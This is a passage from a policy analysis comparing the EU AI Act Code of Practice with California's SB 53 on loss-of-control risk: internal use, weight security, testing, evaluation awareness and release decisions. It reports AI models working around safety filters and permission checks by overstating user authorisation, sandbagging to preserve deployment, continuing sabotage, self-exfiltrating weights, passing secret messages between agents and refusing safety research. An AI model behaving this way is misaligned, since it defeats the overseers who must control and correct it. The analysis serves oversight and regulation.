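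These evaluations have consequences under Measure 4.2, which allows a signatory to continue developing a model, release it or use it only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. A signatory may therefore have to stop employees from using a model, or stop training it, before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

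That decision may rest on little evidence. The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market and in certain later situations, but it doesn't specifically require one before internal use. A company could let agents work on its security software after only a few automated tests. Light testing is reasonable for a model that only summarises meetings, but for an agent with access to the company's safeguards, it would be wiser to do the loss-of-control part of the full assessment before internal use. This need not add much work overall, because signatories don't have to repeat earlier assessment work that is still appropriate.

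In the Model Report, the company must explain how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the report is due around release, so California may receive a summary of the risks from internal use months before the AI Office receives the Model Report.

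### Protecting the weights from people and from the model

Under Commitment 6, signatories must provide adequate cybersecurity for a model and the machines that hold it. They first choose a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without government backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Signatories must also add any other attackers they expect, which for a leading developer would probably include foreign governments.

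The Code defines insider threats to include hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include self-exfiltration, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The definition also covers accidental leaks. A company that protects its weights only from theft by humans would therefore not satisfy the commitment.

Appendix 4 lists the objectives that the security measures must achieve. For loss of control, the most relevant are:

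- accounting for every stored copy of the weights
- preventing unauthorised copying and access, including while the model is running
- limiting which people and programs can reach the weights
- reducing the risk of self-exfiltration
- reducing the risk of sabotage to training and use
- detecting suspicious activity and responding in time

The appendix pairs each objective with a standard measure. A signatory may replace a measure if the alternative achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. Several measures, such as background checks, make sense only for people. An agent with legitimate access to the training code is a harder case, because blocking its access would also stop its work. The company therefore has to check how the agent uses that access.

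A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a weaker model may be more likely to sabotage its developer's work, and the availability of a more capable one doesn't reduce that danger. The exemption removes only the security commitment, so the signatory must still assess loss of control and apply other safeguards.

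The comparison can be difficult because the Code doesn't specify whether the exemption applies if a model is worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but better at hacking. The exemption can also end during training, because an early version may be weaker than the best open-weight model and a later one stronger. It would be simpler to secure the weights from the start than to keep checking whether the exemption still applies.

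The commitment requires the company to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has abandoned the model.

### Does the AI Act reach a model that never goes on the market?

A company that intends to release a model in the EU has fairly clear duties during development. It is much less clear whether the AI Act covers a model that the company only ever uses itself, and Pistillo calls this an open question. The Code can't settle it, because it is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't extend the Act's scope.

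The argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside the company starts with Article 2, which distinguishes AI models from AI systems (models built into usable software). The Act applies to companies that place a system on the market or "put it into service", which includes supplying it for their own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, lawmakers covered a company's own use of systems but deliberately left out its own use of models.

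"Placing on the market" could be read to include a company's own business use. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model, paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. But few people would say that a company puts a product on the market when it gives it to its own engineers. Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would erase most of the difference between the two terms.

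A better argument relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves such a system, because a model needs software, tools and permissions to do useful work. Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not the most capable models.

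This argument depends heavily on recital 97, and recitals explain EU law but can't override its articles. Pistillo uses that principle to reject a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research. A company could use it to challenge the argument from recital 97. The best reply is that recital 97 interprets "placing on the market" without contradicting it, but no court appears to have decided the point.

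According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and if people's rights aren't affected. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the models this section is about.

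The European Commission's later *General FAQ* also suggests, though less directly, that the Act can cover a model used only inside the company. It counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An agent that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot could meet that test. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines.

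Two exceptions for research make it less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exception as covering the work of making a model but not the model's later use as a research assistant.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which separates small, controlled experiments from work on products. A deliberately flawed model that researchers train to study deception would probably be exempt, while one that improves the company's next commercial model would not. The comparison has limits because some scientific experiments, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are large but aren't work on products. A discovery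 made for scientific reasons may also end up in a product a year later.

A company can most easily avoid the Act by keeping its internal use outside the EU, because every way the Act could apply requires some link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the model. If an American company keeps a model on American servers and lets only its American staff use it, the case for coverage is weak. The Act can apply to foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU, but that provision concerns systems, while the duties on systemic risk concern models.

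The case for coverage is therefore strong when staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model as part of an AI system, and weak when the company keeps the model entirely outside the EU. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the full assessment and the Model Report are due before that use begins, including for models that the company releases later.

### What companies disclose about internal use

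OpenAI's framework covers models deployed externally, and "in some cases" models in internal use, for risks that result from circumventing oversight, but it doesn't specify which cases. This is narrower than SB 53, where circumventing oversight is only one example of the risks from internal use. Suppose an unsupervised internal agent attacks another company's computers because its task seems to require it. The agent may not have circumvented any oversight, but the attack could still involve a catastrophic risk under the statute.

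OpenAI has a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes beyond the law, so its practice may be broader. But SB 53 requires the published framework to cover internal use, and OpenAI names the narrower document as its framework under that law. The simplest fix would be to remove "in some cases" and list the internal uses that require an assessment.

OpenAI's wording on evaluations is also cautious, saying only that it "may from time to time" run lighter ones. Its examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe a model's risks have changed materially. Neither is a fixed stage of training or internal use. The fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more specific. On security, OpenAI says it screens staff, monitors for unusual activity and runs models in restricted environments with limited outside connections by default.

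Other companies' thresholds trigger particular checks on internal use, such as Google's safety argument and Anthropic's logging of development work. Public assessments are rarer. Two examples from 2026 are Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their assessments of internal use, so outsiders will still depend on voluntary reports like these.

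### Four months of internal use

This example uses the same invented company, which starts training on 1 April 2026 and releases its model in California and the EU on 1 October. It has revenue of $2 billion and has signed the Code. Its staff start using an unfinished version on 1 June, widely enough that its framework counts this as extensive use. The table is based on the assumptions that the three-month schedule starts that day and that internal use doesn't count as placing the model on the market.

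| Date in 2026 | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 April | The framework applies, including its rules on unreleased weights | Lighter evaluations at trigger points; security for the weights, unless the model is still exempt |
| Before 1 June | Review of risk assessments and safeguards | Decision that the risks of using the model are acceptable; a lighter evaluation if staff access is a trigger point |
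| 20 July, when agents gain permission to change important code | New assessment, if the framework calls for one | Lighter evaluation, if new permissions are a trigger point |
| 1 September | First summary to the Office of Emergency Services | No report due |
| By 1 October | Transparency report | Full assessment and Model Report, including an account of the internal use |
| 1 December | Second summary, if there are further assessments | Assessment continues |

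Only one summary reaches the state before release. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, the first would arrive on 1 December, two months after release. The statute doesn't specify when the first period begins. A company that counted from the start of training would send summaries on 1 July and 1 October.

If the company discovers on 10 July that the model has copied its weights to an outside server, the Code requires an initial report to the AI Office by 15 July. California requires a report only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, for example because somebody was hurt. The company would then have until 25 July to report it, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

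If employees in a Paris office use the model from 1 June and the broad reading of the Act is correct, the full assessment and the Model Report are due four months earlier than the table shows. The company could avoid that uncertainty by withholding the model from its EU staff until release, or by finishing the assessment before they start using it.

If the company cancels the release in September but keeps using the model, it never has to publish a transparency report on it. The company must still follow its framework and send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments. In the EU, the Model Report is no longer due unless the internal use already counted as placing on the market.

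## Testing for loss of control before release

A developer needs evidence to tell which of its thresholds a model has reached. The Code specifies how signatories must gather that evidence and how good it must be. SB 53 prescribes no tests and mostly holds large developers to the testing they promise in their own frameworks.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Under the Code, signatories follow the same steps for each systemic risk, including loss of control. They first write scenarios describing how the risk could materialise (Measure 2.2). The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios or level of detail, and requires only that both be "appropriate". For example, a scenario might describe a coding agent that weakens its company's monitoring because the monitoring gets in its way, then makes software changes that nobody would have approved.

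Signatories also collect general information (Measure 3.1), such as incident records, research and forecasts, and use it to design their tests. After the break-ins of 2026, a signatory would find it hard to defend tests that don't check whether an agent stays inside its test environment.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access, or effects, depending on the risk. In a capability test for the monitoring scenario, testers would tell the agent to weaken a monitor without alerting anyone and record how often it succeeds. In a test of its tendencies, they would give it ordinary work and the same opportunity, and record whether it tries. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. Few test designers would have thought to check whether hundreds of agents would leave one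 another secret messages, as OpenAI's did in July.

Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) connects these results into a path from the model's behaviour to the harm. Signatories then estimate the probability and severity of that harm (Measure 3.4). Suppose a company's tests suggest that:

- the agent tries to weaken the monitoring in at most 0.1 per cent of sessions
- the monitor misses 20 per cent of those attempts
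- human reviewers miss 10 per cent of the attempts that get past the monitor

The probability that an attempt succeeds in a given session is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or 20 successes in a million sessions. This calculation assumes that the agent's attempts in real use are as easy to catch as those in the tests. If the agent tries only when it expects the monitor to fail, far more attempts will succeed. To estimate severity, the company also has to consider what the agent could reach once nobody was watching it.

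The Code doesn't require signatories to estimate risk in numbers. They may, for example, rate a risk as "moderate" or put it in a grid of likelihood and impact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes risk in words. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". The report also assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, which the Code doesn't require.

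Verbal risk estimates avoid false precision, but developers cannot combine "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" by multiplying them, and two readers may understand each phrase differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's marginal risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. A company could reduce the ambiguity by publishing a probability range for each phrase.

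### Standards for the tests

Appendix 3 sets the standards for the full assessment before release. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so a signatory can't simply repeat last year's tests. They must also have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Enough runs, repeated under varied conditions, help to establish it.
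- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Testers must also draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. A model might do badly on a test because it lacked a tool or enough computing time, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both problems, such as fine-tuning the model or changing its instructions. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which customers will use it. For loss of control, matching customers' conditions usually matters more, because there may be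 no human attacker. For example, testing a model only in a chat window isn't enough if the company plans to sell it as an agent with access to a browser and a code editor.

Evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That version is useful for measuring capability because it seldom refuses a task. It is a poor guide to the release version's tendencies, which safety training may have changed, so a company needs to test both versions.

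The teams also need enough time, computing power and staff. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. A shorter period is possible, but a signatory that allows five days for a new kind of test should expect to explain why.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They can't depend on the signatory financially or operationally, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. The signatory must give them adequate access and time. It may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which stops it from studying an outside test and training its model to pass.

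The first exception applies when the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It may then proceed without a qualified evaluator, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

If the hypothetical company releasing its model on 1 October 2026 uses the Code's example periods for both the public call and the tests, it needs 40 business days in total and has to open the call by 6 August. Opening it that day would leave no time for contracts, public holidays or repeating a test that went wrong.

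The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the reference model. The signatory must know the reference model well. That model must also have either completed the Code's full assessment or reached the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under Appendix 2, the new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

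1. The signatory foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, including in their tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify for the exception, because it usually beats its predecessors on the benchmarks. The exception mainly helps with smaller, cheaper versions. That makes sense for weapons, because a less knowledgeable model is less helpful to an attacker, but less sense for loss of control, because a weaker model can be worse at following instructions.

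The third condition should exclude such a model, but it refers only to *known* differences, so a signatory that hasn't compared the two models' tendencies may not know of any. A careful signatory would repeat its tests of tendencies before relying on the exception. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### What SB 53 requires instead

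According to the text reproduced by AGORA, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses its thresholds and how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify scenarios, a testing period or protection against sandbagging. In its transparency report, the company must summarise the assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. If its framework didn't promise outside testing of a particular model, the company could apparently report that there was none.

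A company can make the Code's standards enforceable under California law by adopting them in its framework. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both regimes, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models and their test results. Under this framework, Anthropic has external evaluators test versions of its models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. A company that skips an external test promised in its framework could therefore breach SB 53.

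### Tests of capability

METR's recent tests of Anthropic's models mostly concern AI research, which is relevant because the Code lists autonomously creating or improving AI as a source of loss of control. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

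If a model solves most of the available tasks, a company that uses capability thresholds can't use the test to show that the model remains below the next tier. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

METR has increasingly used other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for the same length of time and used five tasks. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

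METR had ten business days, half the time the Code gives as an example. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code's figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer. But readers shouldn't treat METR's evaluation as an independent test for loss of control as a whole.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) when it released the two models on 9 November. METR (2026) had tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR wasn't paid for the work, which makes its evaluation more independent. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

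METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

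Even with good access, evaluators can disagree about what the evidence means. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

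### Tests of tendency

The tests closest to the Code's idea of loss of control examine whether a model undermines the people directing it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether several Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no unprompted sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with the research, whereas refusals had been frequent in earlier rounds of testing. Refusals are relevant to control too, because people can't fully direct a model that declines safety work.

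AISI also ran "continuation" tests, which checked whether a model would carry on with sabotage that had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. This behaviour could matter if one agent takes over another's work, but the percentages don't measure how often a model would sabotage real research, because the tests supplied the first step.

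Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in simulations and monitored its own internal use of the model. In the simulations, the model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it also started other agents with permission checks switched off. These events made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its user's task. The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception.

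Evidence from monitoring real work is a better guide to everyday behaviour than a simulation, but it includes only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The rating remained "low" for the 5.2 models, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

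### How much a clean result proves

AISI's finding that Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage sounds decisive, but its weight depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

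The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 1,000 failures.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

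The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean result, and the true rate could be zero. With 100 trials, a clean record would barely distinguish a model that never continues sabotage from one that does so 3 per cent of the time. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent, or 1,600 failures in a million sessions.

A million sessions is not many for a popular model. But to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a company would need about three million test runs without a failure, which is impractical if each run takes an agent hours. Testing can show that failures are rare, but it can't show on its own that a catastrophic failure won't happen, so the company also needs safeguards that work when the model fails.

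The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 1,000 slight variations on each of three scenarios, the model may behave the same way in every variation of a scenario. In the worst case, the company has only three independent observations, and the exact upper bound is 63 per cent. Adding new scenarios would then be much more useful than rerunning the old ones.

The measured rate of bad behaviour also depends on whether the company counts completions or sessions. If an agent behaves badly in 0.01 per cent of completions and produces 200 completions per session, about 2 per cent of sessions will contain at least one instance, assuming the instances are independent. The company also needs to correct the rate for missed cases. If its monitoring catches only a fifth of them, the true rate is five times the recorded one.

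The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. A company could run millions of trials on short, harmless coding tasks and learn almost nothing about an agent that spends a week managing a server. No formula can correct for that difference, so the Code requires external validity as well as accurate results.

### When the model recognises the test

A test may closely resemble real use and still fail if the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is not evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

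In one set of tests, Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations where it could commit blackmail or frame somebody for a crime. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test, and the company suspected that the model also recognised tests without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Apollo Research later found that Meta's Muse Spark said it was being tested at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had evaluated. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps to tempt it into misbehaving. It also took covert actions and underperformed on purpose to preserve its deployment. Its recognition of testing affected a test of capability as well as tests of behaviour.

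Developers can't easily train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment in which researchers removed every example of a model stating this awareness from one stage of the training data. Such statements still became more common during later training. Since this happened even in a small training run, he expects the same for any developer that trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

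Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the 5.2 models' internal states as well as in their written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that awareness appears to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

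Suppose the model recognised the test in the same share of 3,000 clean runs, 43 per cent, and behaved well in those runs only for that reason. The company would have to discard 1,290 runs. The remaining 1,710 would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.18 per cent, or roughly 1,750 failures in a million sessions instead of 1,000. Even this bound is optimistic, because the model probably recognises the most dramatic scenarios most easily, and those are often the ones that matter for loss of control. If it recognised every test, the clean runs would set no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

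Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes a situation is fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This may have contributed to Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which the models had been told they were in a simulation. The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice but says little about whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

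That criticism is fair, but a developer can partly answer it. It could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, or suppress the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. It could also compare test results with monitored internal use, where the work is real. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model may miss some signs of a test and detect others that the researchers overlooked. But if the failure rate rose from zero to 2 per cent without those signs, the developer would know not to rely on its 3,000 clean runs.

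## Deciding whether the model may be released

After testing, the Code allows a signatory to release a model only if the risk is acceptable, and each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, but it makes a company's own rule legally binding. Neither requires a regulator's approval before release.

### The Code's stop rule

According to Samwald and colleagues, Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must determine this for each risk it has identified, including loss of control, and for the overall risk. The risks of loss of control and hacking could therefore each be acceptable separately but unacceptable when combined.

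The company must determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds. If the tests are inconclusive, it has to wait. Finding no evidence of danger isn't enough if the tests could easily have missed it.

If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the signatory must:

1. hold the model back or restrict its release, for example through the licence or limits on use
2. add safety or security measures
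3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again

The words "foreseeably soon" matter when a model is safe now but an update due next month will let it work unattended for days.

The company has to reassess the risks because a new safeguard can cause new problems. One of the Code's examples is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

Even one more round of tests can delay a launch. The invented company in the earlier examples plans to release its model on 1 October 2026. If the company decides on 15 September that its monitoring is too weak, and the new tests take 20 business days, they will end on 13 October even if engineers fix the monitoring overnight.

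The Code doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a company could keep testing until the model passes. If each round has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the company changes nothing important in between, the chance of at least one pass in three independent rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A careful company would count the failed rounds as evidence against the model. The AI Office can check whether a company has done this, because the Model Report must include all relevant test results.

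Under the Code, a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It may submit its Model Report as late as release day, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The company must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, but it may answer that they don't.

Each signatory writes its own criterion for acceptable risk, so two signatories could get the same results for equally capable models, and one could release its model while the other withheld it, without either breaking the Code. But each must justify its criterion in its framework, which the AI Office can read in full.

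### What the safety margin must cover

A signatory has to apply its criterion with a safety margin, so a model that only just passes should not go out. The margin must allow for three uncertainties:

- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
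- The safeguards may fail because somebody, or the model itself, gets round them or switches them off.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't set its size. A company can base it on its own record. Suppose a risk tier starts at 40-hour projects and the company's new model manages 28-hour projects in tests. Its earlier models typically improved by a quarter after release, as customers built better tools, and their true abilities were about 1.2 times what the tests had shown. The adjusted figure is then 28 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 42 hours, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

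For loss of control, the hardest uncertainty to allow for is the failure of safeguards. In the earlier monitoring example, an agent tried to weaken the monitoring in 0.1 per cent of sessions, and 20 attempts per million sessions got past both the automated monitor and the human reviewers. If the agent can switch the monitor off first, only the reviewers are left to catch it, and 100 attempts get through. If it can also forge the records the reviewers read, all 1,000 get through. The original estimate multiplied the two failure rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. That is a poor assumption when the same agent is trying to defeat both.

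OpenAI addresses the first two uncertainties sensibly. It treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Its framework is vaguer about the risk that safeguards fail. OpenAI considers whether they are sufficient, but doesn't explain how much it allows for a model defeating them, and it gives no figure for any margin.

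### Safeguards and staged access

A company that fails its own criterion can add safeguards and try again. Measure 5.1 requires them to be appropriate, robust against deliberate attack and suited to the way the company distributes the model. The Code gives examples but makes none of them compulsory. These are the most relevant to loss of control:

- removing training data that could teach the model to write out reasoning that doesn't match what it does
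- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- making its written reasoning easier to inspect
- stopping it from subverting other safeguards
- giving agents identifiers and tracking incidents, so that people can trace a runaway agent
- staging access, by starting with vetted users or withholding the weights at first

Another of the Code's example safeguards, training a model to refuse certain requests, helps less against loss of control because there may be no harmful request to refuse. The Code's examples of deliberate attacks also involve people, who might trick or retrain the model. For loss of control, the company should test whether the model can defeat the safeguards by itself.

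Many safeguards stop working once the weights are public. The developer can't monitor a model on somebody else's computer, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove its restraints. Withholding the weights at first lets the company observe the hosted model before publishing them, which it can't undo. The Code doesn't specify how long the company should wait or what it should learn by waiting. A 30-day wait doesn't reduce the risk if the company will publish the weights whatever it finds.

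Staged access can also provide evidence that tests can't. If 100 vetted customers each ran 1,000 sessions a day, they would complete three million sessions in 30 days. If none failed, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

This evidence is weaker if the monitoring misses failures, and vetted customers may be more careful than the general public. Any failure also happens in a real customer's systems. The company should therefore expand access based on what it finds rather than on fixed dates.

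Releasing a model in stages doesn't postpone the duties that apply before release, because supplying the model to even one paying customer normally counts as a release under both sets of rules.

### SB 53 has no ban, but promises bind

SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but the law doesn't prescribe what the company must decide. If its framework didn't say when to stop a release, a company could review an assessment that found a serious chance of catastrophe, release the model anyway and publish a summary of the assessment the same day.

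Other laws still apply. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

Many companies write their own rules for when not to release a model, and SB 53 makes those rules binding. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce it enough. Because this promise is in OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking it would expose the company to a civil penalty.

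How easily the Attorney General could prove a breach depends on what went wrong:

- If OpenAI decided that the risk was too high and deployed the model anyway, an internal record of the decision would probably be enough.
- If it skipped the evaluations that it promises to run before deployment, the missing results would be strong evidence.
- If it ran the evaluations and wrongly concluded that the risk was acceptable, a breach would be very hard to prove. The framework doesn't define an acceptable level, and it calls the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold a "holistic judgment".

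Promises about procedure are easier to enforce than promises about risk. For example, OpenAI promises to document why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would change that conclusion. An investigator doesn't need to be an expert on AI to check whether this document exists.

A company can also change its rule, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change. It could weaken the rule on 1 September, release the model on 2 September and publish the new text on 1 October. The Attorney General could argue that the old rule applies until the new one is public, because the statute requires companies to publish the framework they comply with. The statute doesn't settle this, so a cautious company would publish the new rule before releasing the model. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it.

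### The ban that California rejected

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which came close to becoming law, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The ban would also have applied to internal use, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

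Critical harms included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Evading control, which is a separate category in SB 53, was not listed separately, but a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity could have covered it.

The bill also required that, before training a model, developers be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so it didn't cover downloaded or stolen copies. Developers had to decide in advance when they would shut the model down, taking into account any disruption this might cause to critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the resources of customers who used enough computing to train such a model. That could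 have helped with runaway copies, since the owner of the machines may be the only one able to stop them.

Even SB 1047 didn't require a regulator to approve each release. The developer would have sent the Attorney General a statement of compliance up to 30 days after the model first went into use. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release. The court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

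| | Code | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
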